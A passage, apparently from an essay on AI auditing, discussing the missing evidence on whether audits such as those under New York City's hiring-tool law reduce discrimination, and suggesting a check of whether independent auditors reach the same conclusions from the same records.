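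Neither side has compared similar companies with and without audits to see whose AI causes less harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether New York City's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. It would be easier to check whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The example company could try this cheaply by giving two outside specialists the same 100 applications and test records and asking each separately whether the screening tool met its limit.
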